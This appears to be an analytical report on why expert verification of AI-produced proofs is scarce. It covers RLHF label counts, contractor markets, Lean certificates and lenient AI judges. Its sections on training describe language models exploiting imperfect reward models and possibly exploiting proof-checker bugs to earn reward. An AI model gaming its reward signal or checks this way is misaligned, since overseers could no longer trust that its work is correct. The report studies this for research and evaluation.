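Published sets of human preferences are much larger than a year's 260 verdicts. Contractors working with Ouyang and colleagues ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking even four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, so the reward model learned from at least about 200,000.

The datasets soon grew. *HelpSteer* (2023) lists 337,700 conversations in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic. Meta collected over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in 14 weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023). That is more than 70,000 a week on average.

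Later datasets relied more on people with relevant training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, contains 40,476 comparisons, of which 4,918 concern science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) and 8,857 concern code. Annotators needed a degree in a relevant subject for the STEM comparisons and experience as software engineers for the code. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on the whole dataset, and three to five judged each comparison. They could search the web but not consult a language model.

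Those specialists judged responses to prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, not frontier tasks. The responses averaged about 1,700 characters, or less than a page, and a person with a chemistry degree might compare two of them in minutes. The dataset therefore shows that a company can hire thousands of educated judges, but not that it could find as many for research problems.

The table shows how long the 30 specialists would take to supply each number of verdicts at five a week.

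| Use | Number | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts ranked for Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 | 127 years |
| Comparisons in *Llama 2* | Over 1,000,000 | Over 3,800 years |
| All comparisons from Wang and colleagues | 40,476 | 156 years |
| Their science and mathematics comparisons | 4,918 | 19 years |
| A test with 100 solutions | 100 | 20 weeks |
| First Proof's June batch | 39 | 8 weeks |

Specialised training may need far fewer labels, but even a tenth of the science comparisons would keep the pool busy for almost two years.

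The count could also be lower, because not every verdict produces a usable label. Wang and colleagues discarded a comparison if any annotator said neither response was valid, or if the annotators disagreed strongly. On research problems, that rule would discard a lot of expert work. First Proof's editors rejected 19 of the 39 solutions in the June batch, so two solutions picked at random would both be rejects about 23% of the time. Two attempts at the same hard problem would probably both fail more often than that.

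Evaluation needs far fewer judgments than training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used 200,000 prompts to train models at Google DeepMind and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Tests of research mathematics are smaller still. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes one with 100 questions from 49 mathematicians. Each question has a single well-defined answer, so once the mathematicians have written the questions, scoring another model takes little or none of their time.

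A test that requires proofs needs new verdicts for every model, and 20 weeks may be too long to wait for them. First Proof began testing ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on 28 May and GPT-6 Astra on 2 October, about 18 weeks later. If verdicts on the older model had taken 20 weeks, they would have arrived after its successor was available.

### Training on out-of-date labels

If labels arrive late, the model being trained may no longer produce the kind of outputs the experts judged. The reward model then has to score outputs unlike any in its own training data.

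Suppose the wrong proofs from an early version of a language model mostly rely on false lemmas, and experts spend three months marking them down. By the time the labels arrive, the model has stopped inventing lemmas and instead cites true ones where their conditions don't hold. A reward model trained on the labels has learned to penalise false lemmas, but few of the labelled proofs misapply true ones, so it may give high scores to proofs that do.

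Overoptimisation is the exploitation of an imperfect reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts early work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who measured it using a stronger reward model in place of human judgment. They found that training a language model hard can eventually make it worse.

Developers responded by collecting labels repeatedly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic gathered new comparisons of its latest models' outputs and trained a new model in each round. Anthropic and Meta typically did this every week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). A large workforce of ordinary contractors can supply labels that often, but the 30 specialists would contribute only five verdicts to each weekly round.

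New labels also became less informative as the models improved. In Meta's later batches, annotators rated many more pairs as nearly equal and far fewer as clearly different. The same may happen with research proofs, where experts could spend ten hours on a pair and find little difference.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that even with unlimited labels, training may fall short of the best possible language model if all the labels describe the starting model's outputs. A reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, so training makes it most accurate on the outputs it sees most often. The reward model that best fits the starting outputs may therefore fit poorly the outputs the language model produces later in training.

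In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) study how much new labels help. They ran four rounds of labelling and training on a small language model, with a larger model in place of human judges and 1,000 prompts in each round. When they trained the small model hard after one round of labels, its quality collapsed. It held up much better after further rounds, although the gains shrank after the third and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

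Old labels were still useful in these experiments, where reward models trained on labels from every round did better than those trained only on the latest labels. An expert's judgment can therefore be useful even if it arrives late. A proof that an expert has correctly judged valid also stays valid however much the model changes.

Continuing to train in the meantime was riskier. Restarting from the original language model in each round gave the most reliable results, and a language model that had already learned to exploit its reward model was hard to repair. A developer who keeps training while waiting for experts may therefore have to discard that training. If the 30 specialists had supplied the labels, each round of 1,000 would have taken nearly four years.

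*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) also provides some evidence of the problem from a working product, a chatbot whose developers added new preference data to the reward model's training set in batches. When tested on later batches before it was trained on them, the reward model predicted people's choices correctly about 55–60% of the time for static chat data and 50–55% for interactive chat data. Guessing would give 50%. The model's accuracy on a batch improved once the developers trained it on that batch. Delay may not explain all of the low accuracy, because people's tastes in conversation differ and even a current reward model would make many mistakes.

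Asghari and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, where labels arrive almost instantly. Their simplest method collected every label on the starting model's outputs before any training began. Another gathered new outputs after every 25,600 labels, and a third updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. They note that the benefit grows as the outputs are refreshed more often. Their best method, which also chose the pairs likely to be most informative, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the simplest method's results with 200,000.

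That is a large saving, but the labels came without delay from a simulator based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 30 specialists would take 13 weeks to supply one batch of 64 labels and 77 years to supply 20,000. Frequent updates therefore don't remove the bottleneck when each label takes days of expert work. The developer has to pause training between batches or continue with an out-of-date reward model.

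Ackermann and colleagues propose a way to make existing labels fit the current model better. Their method gives more weight to comparisons of outputs that the current model is likely to produce. For outputs A and B, the weight is

weight = (P_now(A) × P_now(B)) / (P_start(A) × P_start(B))

where P_start and P_now are the probabilities that the starting model and the current model would write each output. If the current model is twice as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the comparison counts four times as much as before. The method needs no new labels, and it beat standard training on summaries and chatbot replies.

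However, reweighting existing labels can't supply judgments that nobody has made. If a new model solves problems with an argument that the starting model almost never used, there may be no labelled example to give more weight to. When a few examples receive very large weights, an expert's mistake on one of them can also distort the reward model. The method therefore works better for gradual changes in style than for a sudden advance in mathematics.

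### The price of a proof and the price of a verdict

Judging a solution can cost far more than producing it. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions in First Proof's October batch cost $36 in total. The *SciPredict* project's spending works out to about $46 per hour of expert time. At that rate, the nearly 11 hours it took to judge one October solution would cost about $490.

| System | Correct solutions | Computing per solution | Judging per solution |
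|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $3.60 | $490 |
| ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | $189 | $490 |
| Humanize | 0 of 10 | About $200 | $490 |

Judging Astra's solutions would therefore cost about 135 times as much as producing them. First Proof reports a total computing cost of $1,888 for ProofCouncil, and judging its solutions would cost less than three times that. For harder problems, the two costs could be equal. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result in OpenAI's October release took $100 to $1,000 in computing, while 30 hours of judging at $46 an hour would cost $1,380.

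ProofCouncil's computing cost about 50 times as much as Astra's. But a developer also has to pay experts to read the solutions, including the wrong ones. With that expense included, finding one correct solution would cost about $700 with Astra and $750 with ProofCouncil. When judging is this expensive, spending much more on computing can make sense if it reduces the number of wrong answers.

Computing costs are also falling faster than the time experts need to judge solutions. Between June and October, the cost of OpenAI's entry fell by 69% and ProofCouncil's by 41%, and each solved two more problems. The expert time spent judging each solution fell only from about 1.5 days to 1.3, and much of that difference could come from how First Proof assigned its referees.

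Spending 30 hours judging each of OpenAI's 372 results would cost about $510,000 at $46 an hour. Even if the specialists charged five times as much, a large AI company could afford the $2.6 million. But the 30 specialists, working five hours a week each, would still take 74 weeks, unless the higher pay led them to work more hours or attracted other people who could do the work.

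## Can higher pay or more training enlarge the pool?

Higher pay can quickly attract more experts to judging frontier work, but it can't quickly increase the number of people able to do it. AI developers already spend heavily on expert feedback, so the 2026 market gives some idea of how much money can achieve.

Developers buy much of this feedback from intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake, which recruit professionals as contractors. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched technology companies with engineers abroad. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Handshake was a job site for college graduates. Its gross annualised revenue from AI training is nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January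 and no more than $10 million a year earlier, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

Joining doesn't take long. Mercor advertises a job called *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* for people who have a master's degree, are working towards one, or have a few years' experience. Applicants submit a CV, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and take a short paid test. The job pays $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week. According to Mercor's guide for contractors, software tracks the hours of hourly contractors, and each contract has a weekly cap.

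### 44,000 hours a day

In a New York Times story that also ran as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Lora Kelley reported in August that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Mercor gives the same daily figure on its website, with an average rate of $90 an hour. Together they imply

$4,000,000 / $90 ≈ 44,000 hours a day

or about 310,000 hours a week. If 30,000 people share those hours, each works about ten hours a week, which fits the advertisement. The average rate is uncertain, though. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives $110 for October, which would lower the total to about 36,000 hours a day.

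The thirty specialists in the earlier example supply 150 hours a week, and Mercor buys about 2,000 times as much. The specialists would need 74 weeks to spend 30 hours on each of OpenAI's 372 results. If any contractor could judge any proof, Mercor's contractors could do the same work in about a quarter of a day.

But most of these contractors judge ordinary professional work. Mercor, for example, has advertised jobs for emergency physicians, software engineers, management consultants and specialists in pay and benefits. It says its network has more than five million experts, over sixty times the estimated number of research mathematicians in the world. Many thousands of people can judge whether a legal memo or a treatment plan meets professional standards, while a subfield of mathematics may have a few dozen qualified judges.

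### What an hour costs

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats rates that Bloomberg found in recruiters' advertisements in October. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives medians from many platforms' public listings, and the figures below are for early December. The median of all 3,262 rates in the same site's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* was $50 an hour.

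| Work | Advertised rate per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Law, medicine and finance at Surge AI, US roles | $300 (median) | AITraining.jobs |
| Medicine and nursing at Handshake | $180 (median) | AITraining.jobs |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineering | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Mathematics and science, all platforms, US roles | $90 (median) | AITraining.jobs |

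These are advertised rates, so they don't show how many hours anyone works at them. They also seem to depend more on what people can earn elsewhere than on how rare their knowledge is. Condensed matter physicists are much scarcer than lawyers, yet the top rate for a civil rights attorney is more than twice the top rate for a condensed matter physicist.

Mercor pays no more for mathematics and science work than its average for all work. If developers were competing for research mathematicians on these platforms, the rates would probably be higher. Developers either buy little research-level judgment there or recruit research mathematicians privately.

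### Buying a whole subject

In the middle estimate for mathematics, about 130 people in the world know the techniques a particular proof relies on, and one in ten of them is free and willing to judge it. The table shows what higher pay could add if each verdict takes 30 hours of expert time.

| | People | Hours each per week | Verdicts per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten is willing | 13 | 5 | 2 |
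| Half are willing, and each gives more time | 65 | 10 | 22 |
| Everyone works full time | 130 | 40 | 173 |

At $170 an hour, the last row would cost about $46 million a year, less than Mercor pays out in two weeks. A large AI company could afford that, but nobody in the subject would have time left to prove theorems, referee papers or supervise students. Even then, the 130 specialists would need more than three and a half years to judge 33,000 items, the number of prompts Ouyang and colleagues used for their rankings.

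The middle row is a more realistic aim, and ten times as many verdicts would be a big improvement. But the extra hours would still come out of research, teaching and refereeing, and nobody knows what rate of pay would persuade half of a field to take part.

### Experts who decline

Some qualified people are unavailable for reasons that have little to do with pay. Abouzaid and colleagues required everyone who wrote a problem for First Proof to confirm that they would not work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. Seventeen people wrote the ten problems in the June batch. The organisers presumably wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, not the companies' money, since they accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. Independent tests need experts who don't work for the companies being tested, so those experts can't also supply the companies with training labels.

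Other mathematicians object to what the companies are doing. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week later it had over 7,000 signatures, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

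The medallists argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They object to rushed announcements that leave no time to write up the ideas properly or cite earlier work. They warn that AI's ideas would "never become fully alive" without willing mathematicians to develop them. But they don't mention paid work for AI companies, call for a boycott or ask anyone to stop checking AI proofs, and they accept that AI could improve the study of mathematics.

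A signature therefore shows discontent but doesn't commit anyone to refuse work. Even if all 7,000 signatories were research mathematicians and all of them refused, the worldwide pool would shrink by about 9%. A 9% loss would remove about one person in the subject with 13 available judges, though refusals could cluster in certain fields.

Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) deal with paid work more directly in the earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. They acknowledge that industry has offered mathematicians "lucrative jobs" while universities are short of money. They ask mathematicians to enter only partnerships that respect the declaration's values, such as proper credit and proofs that others can verify, and to withdraw from harmful work if necessary, but they don't ask them to turn these jobs down. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration,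 and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

Developers might therefore persuade some experts to do the work by changing its terms, such as by crediting earlier research, releasing proofs promptly and letting contractors speak openly about company policies. Contractors would also need to know who the customer is. On one Mercor project that 凤凰网 describes, managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told contractors whose AI they were training or what for. A mathematician who wanted to follow the Leiden recommendations couldn't check whether that client respected them.

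Some experts take an interest in AI without being paid. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, says OpenAI has given him early access to some of its models and free use of others, but has never paid him. He agreed with much of the September declaration but thought it could imply that mathematicians who mainly enjoy solving problems have the wrong attitude.

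### Years to train a judge

A doctorate in mathematics in the United States usually takes five or six years. American universities award roughly 2,000 doctorates in mathematics and statistics a year. If these were spread evenly over the 63 subject headings, and one graduate in ten within a subject knew the techniques for a particular kind of proof, about three new graduates a year would be able to judge such proofs, and some of them would leave research.

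If a developer paid for extra students to start in autumn 2027, the first would finish in about 2032. By contrast, First Proof tested two successive OpenAI models only 18 weeks apart. Training takes even longer in medicine, where an American vascular surgeon spends four years at medical school and at least five in surgical training, then needs years of practice to judge an unusual operation.

AI may also make new specialists harder to train. The medallists explain that mathematicians often give students problems chosen to develop their skills. A student who can get the answer from a model may learn less from the problem, and a university may see less reason to fund the student. Alper and colleagues warn that AI's effects on the profession often fall hardest on students and people early in their careers.

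Retraining an expert from a neighbouring subject is much faster. Suppose a number theorist needs three months of full-time study to referee a certain kind of proof in operator algebras. At $170 an hour, 520 hours of study would cost about $88,000, which is little for an AI company. But the number theorist could have used that time to judge 52 number theory proofs at ten hours each, so retraining makes sense only if the developer expects a steady supply of proofs in the new subject. If the next burst of AI results is in another subject, such as matroid theory, the expert would have to retrain again.

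### Hiring the wrong people

Higher pay attracts unqualified applicants as well as qualified ones, and some applicants exaggerate or invent their credentials. Suppose one applicant in 100 can judge a certain kind of research, and a screening test accepts 90% of those people and 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 applicants, it accepts 90 qualified people and 495 unqualified ones, so only about 15% of the recruits can do the job. If higher pay doubles the number of unqualified applicants without attracting more qualified ones, the share falls to about 8%.

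Background checks can catch a fake degree, but many people with genuine doctorates can't judge a proof outside their own subject. A harder test would help, but somebody qualified has to write and mark it, which uses up the expert time that the developer is trying to buy.

Contractors may also use a language model to judge the work for them. In 2023 Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, used one to summarise medical abstracts. Those workers had no professional reputation at stake, so specialists may do this less often. But models have improved a lot since then, and delegating a ten-hour evaluation saves far more effort than delegating a short summary.

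A developer may not be able to tell from the verdicts that contractors consulted a model, and time-tracking software on a laptop won't detect a chatbot used on a phone. Two contractors who consult the same model will tend to agree even when it is wrong, and the developer may take their agreement as a sign of accuracy. In the study by Baig and colleagues, the best model matched the official answers on research proposals 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for researchers. If a third of the researchers had copied the model's answers, the researchers' average would have fallen to about 71%.

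Unstable work can lower quality too. 凤凰网 reports that a writer with the pseudonym Katya joined several hundred people on a Mercor project, writing questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over. She was then offered work evaluating chatbot conversations. The induction was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. She was afraid of losing that job as well, so she worked until she had to sleep.

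Mercor's own business can change as abruptly. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company lost its work for Meta because of a data breach. Someone who has lost a job may put up with this uncertainty, but a professor with a salary and a full timetable has little reason to.

### Will the market clear?

The evidence suggests that the market for ordinary professional work can clear, meaning that specialists offer as many hours at the going rate as developers want to buy. Handshake's revenue from AI training grew at least a hundredfold in about a year, so it evidently found people to do the work. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the workforce includes professionals facing layoffs, people with full-time jobs who want extra income,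 and recent graduates with advanced degrees who are struggling to find work.

Investors expect the growth to continue. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, and argued that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. As Mercor's chief executive, Foody has an obvious interest in this view, but models still have a lot of room to improve at professional work. The best result Mercor lists on an attorney-built benchmark of 1,749 legal tasks is 27%.

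Developers could also pay research specialists far more than they do now. At $1,000 an hour, having specialists spend 30 hours on each of OpenAI's 372 results would cost about $11 million, less than Mercor pays out in three days. That rate would probably attract some retired mathematicians, people who had left for finance, and academics who currently refuse.

The case against is that nearly all the growth so far has been in occupations with many qualified people. Handshake can recruit another thousand doctors because there are many more to draw on. If only 130 people know the relevant techniques in a subject, the 131st has to study for months or years first, however high the pay. Proofs and Prompts also published a reply to the medallists from Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI system produces. Some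 subjects have so few experts that this would require the entire field.

Even in a subject with few specialists, the price of a verdict could rise until developers wanted only as many as the specialists were willing to give. They might give 22 a week, which is plenty for testing a model but far too few for training one in the usual way.

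## Can proof checkers, tests and AI judges take the experts' place?

Developers who can't hire enough experts can automate some of the judging. In mathematics, a proof checker can do most of the verification if someone has written the proof in a language it can read. Automated tests are a weaker check on software, since METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed them. An AI judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs, can assess almost any kind of work, but it makes mistakes, and someone has to measure its error rate.

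### What the computer checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A theorem in Lean has a statement, which sets out the claim with every term defined, and a proof, which Lean expands into a very long chain of elementary logical steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. It would reject any proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime, because that claim is false and valid steps cannot prove a false claim.

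A person still has to read the statement being proved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent advocate of Lean, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

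People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone writes a theorem about even primes greater than 2. There are no such numbers, so Lean would accept a proof of any claim about them.

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), by the technology company noze, describes two other ways to get a worthless certificate. A file can add its own axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, or leave a gap marked with the word "sorry". Software can find both, so they take up little of an expert's time.

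### Twelve statements instead of 249 pages

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems, including the theorem in quantum information that Yuen was too busy to read. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean certificate for each argument.

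The manuscripts total 249 pages. First Proof's June batch took about 1.5 referee-days for 12 pages, and at that rate refereeing the manuscripts would take about 31 days of work by specialists in some eight fields. But OpenAI also listed the twelve main results, with the name and location of each formal statement. As noze points out, anyone checking the translation into Lean needs to read only those twelve statements. The company found no gaps or extra axioms in the ten main files.

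Reading twelve statements can still take several experts, because the reader of each one has to know both Lean and the statement's subject. Few people who know what a non-sofic group is, for example, can also judge a statement about lattice cryptography. On the day of the release, OpenAI listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", so human peer review had yet to begin.

OpenAI had relied on people to check a result in May, when its model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The company sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, and nine researchers signed a 19-page companion paper. Repeating that for ten results in eight fields would have taken dozens of specialists.

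### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge's attempts to get a readable version from Claude came to more than 250,000 pages. At First Proof's rate, one person working full-time would need about 125 years to referee that many pages.

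The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks, which follow a list Buzzard had published on 12 November.

They began with the statement, which was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on it more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. Experts in Lean and number theory had also vetted it.

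Dozens of people then compiled the code, and all got the same exported proof. Compiling such large files can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

For the third check, the community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

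Finally, they ran several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, which could let a false proof through, but the checkers are unlikely to all share the same bug. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. All the checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not interfere.

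Most of this work took computing skill and powerful machines, and hardly any of it took knowledge of the new proof. The scarce experts had already written and vetted a definition that anyone can reuse. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib now has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, from more than 700 contributors.

### When the definitions are the hard part

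A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. A mistake in any of them could change what the statement means.

The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. Xena reports that about 5,600 lines contain the definitions a reader would have to trust. Reading them at 300 lines an hour, a suitable pace for ordinary code, would take about 19 hours. The definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups would be much slower to read, and the reader would have to know both Lean and finite group theory. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

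Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the list left out a group, for instance, the theorem would be false and couldn't be proved. A proof is good evidence against many mistakes, but it doesn't rule out one that makes the theorem weaker. The committee that examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof found such a mistake in a certified theorem, which was slightly too weak to support what OpenAI had announced.

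AI may help to find such faults. *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, relies on careful human review. Its organisers also plan to run the company's AlphaProof system on the statements from time to time, because a quick proof of a famous open problem would suggest that its Lean statement is wrong.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that a rushed one would probably do "lasting damage". One obvious risk is that thousands of later theorems could depend on a definition that no expert has read.

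### How much of October's release has a certificate?

Lean code may prove something other than the result it comes with, and many results have no complete certificate. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release had one, or about 156. OpenAI promised to add more as it obtained them. The share doesn't seem to have risen much by 30 November, when *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) still described just under half of the company's results that year as having Lean proofs.

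Buzzard counted 290 theorems with some Lean code and found that for about 38 of them, the code lacks even a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which algebraists have been trying to settle since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "Lean" next to the paper could easily have assumed that the proof of the conjecture had been checked. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but for many of the papers nobody had yet finished them.

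None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had Lean code. This is weak evidence that certificates help, because about 55% of all the manuscripts had no Lean code, so three picked at random would all lack it about 17% of the time. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

### Importance, credit and clarity

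Reviewers of First Proof's October batch scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and a proof checker's certificate establishes only correctness. OpenAI's certified Yang–Mills proof, for example, did not properly credit earlier work. A certificate also doesn't show whether a result is important, because a proof checker accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Somebody still has to decide which of several hundred new theorems deserve a year of study.

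These gaps also affect training. A developer can use the kernel's result as a verifiable reward, so experts don't have to make millions of judgments about correctness. But a valid proof earns the same reward whether it is two pages long or 250,000. To encourage short, clear proofs that cite their sources, the developer needs another signal, and page count is a poor substitute for a reader's judgment. A model could also earn the reward by exploiting a bug in the checker, so the developer has to keep testing the checker.

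### Do proofs need human readers?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made the classic case against relying on formal proofs that computer programs work. Their argument starts with mathematics, where published proofs often contain gaps and errors, so one referee's approval doesn't establish much. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. A formal verification of a program is so long and dull that nobody does this, so De Millo and colleagues concluded that it shouldn't inspire the same confidence.

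The Riemann archive fits their description. Pagel notes that no human has read all 17 million lines. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He wouldn't claim to know that OpenAI's results are true unless he had studied them and been convinced himself.

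The best reply is that people can examine the checker instead of each proof. Its kernel is small and is the same for every proof, and outsiders can write competing kernels, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. The social process still takes place, but it applies to a few programs and a shared library of definitions, which many people read and use. A mathematician who trusts a theorem in a distant field also relies on authority, usually that of two or three referees.

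One of De Millo and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. American and Japanese topologists had announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's mistake. If both groups had written their proofs in Lean using the same definitions, Lean would have rejected at least one of them, unless its checker was faulty.

Human referees could not fully certify Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, and formalizing it took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic produced a much larger formal proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days, so labour is no longer a strong objection to formal proof.

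However, the reply concerns only whether a theorem is true, and readers of a proof also spread its ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's October papers could use them to do all sorts of new things. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Aaronson also thinks it will take years to distil the ideas in the Riemann proof. Experts would do that work after the verdict on the proof, so it needn't delay training or testing a model.

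The 1979 argument is stronger for programs, its original target. A formal proof can show that code does what its specification requires, but the specification may be incomplete. For example, a proof that the billing software met its specification would not have revealed the unwritten reason for the two-second wait.

### AI judges that mark too generously

No proof checker exists for most frontier work. The obvious alternative is an AI judge, which can read ordinary prose and doesn't need a formal statement. Whether it can take the experts' place depends on how closely its marks match theirs.

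Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on their university-level proofs. Five models had written the proofs, and seven AI judges each marked work from all five. Gemini 3.0 Pro was in both groups. Human experts had already scored the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. The judges used two rubrics, one based on an undergraduate course and one on what a specialist would accept. Models drafted the rubrics, and the experts refined them to match their own standards.

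Several judges were too generous:

| Judge | Average score above the experts' |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.36 |

Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every proof the experts did, it must have passed about 70% of the ones they failed. A reward model trained on these grades would learn very little about which proofs are wrong.

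All of these judges are now out of date, as are GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were also on the panel. The results are poor evidence of how generously a current model would grade. But Gonzalez and colleagues did find that skill at solving problems didn't guarantee reliable grading, so developers can't assume that a model that is good at mathematics will also be good at marking it.

### Cheap judges with an answer key

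AI judges do better when they have a correct solution to compare with. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested three cheap open-weight models (models anyone can download) as judges of attempts at 30 olympiad problems. The models saw a correct solution along with each attempt, and Grayzel compared their pass-or-fail grades with a human expert's.

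| Judge | Agreement with experts on 200 attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.0035 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | $0.035 to $0.14 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.0036 |
| Failing every attempt | 71.5% | Nothing |

The two best cheap judges did as well as the two expensive ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, within the uncertainty of the test. Marking a million proofs with GPT-OSS-120B would cost $1,600. Newer models have since replaced both expensive judges, so the study doesn't show that cheap judges match the best ones available now.

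Grayzel then had the three cheap models mark all 1,000 attempts in the benchmark. When a proof needed all three votes to pass, 85.5% of the proofs that passed were valid, and 77.7% of all valid proofs passed. When a majority was enough, 91.2% of valid proofs passed, but only 74.4% of the proofs that passed were valid. A developer who fears false proofs more than missed ones should therefore require all three votes, though about one in seven of the proofs that passed this way was still wrong.

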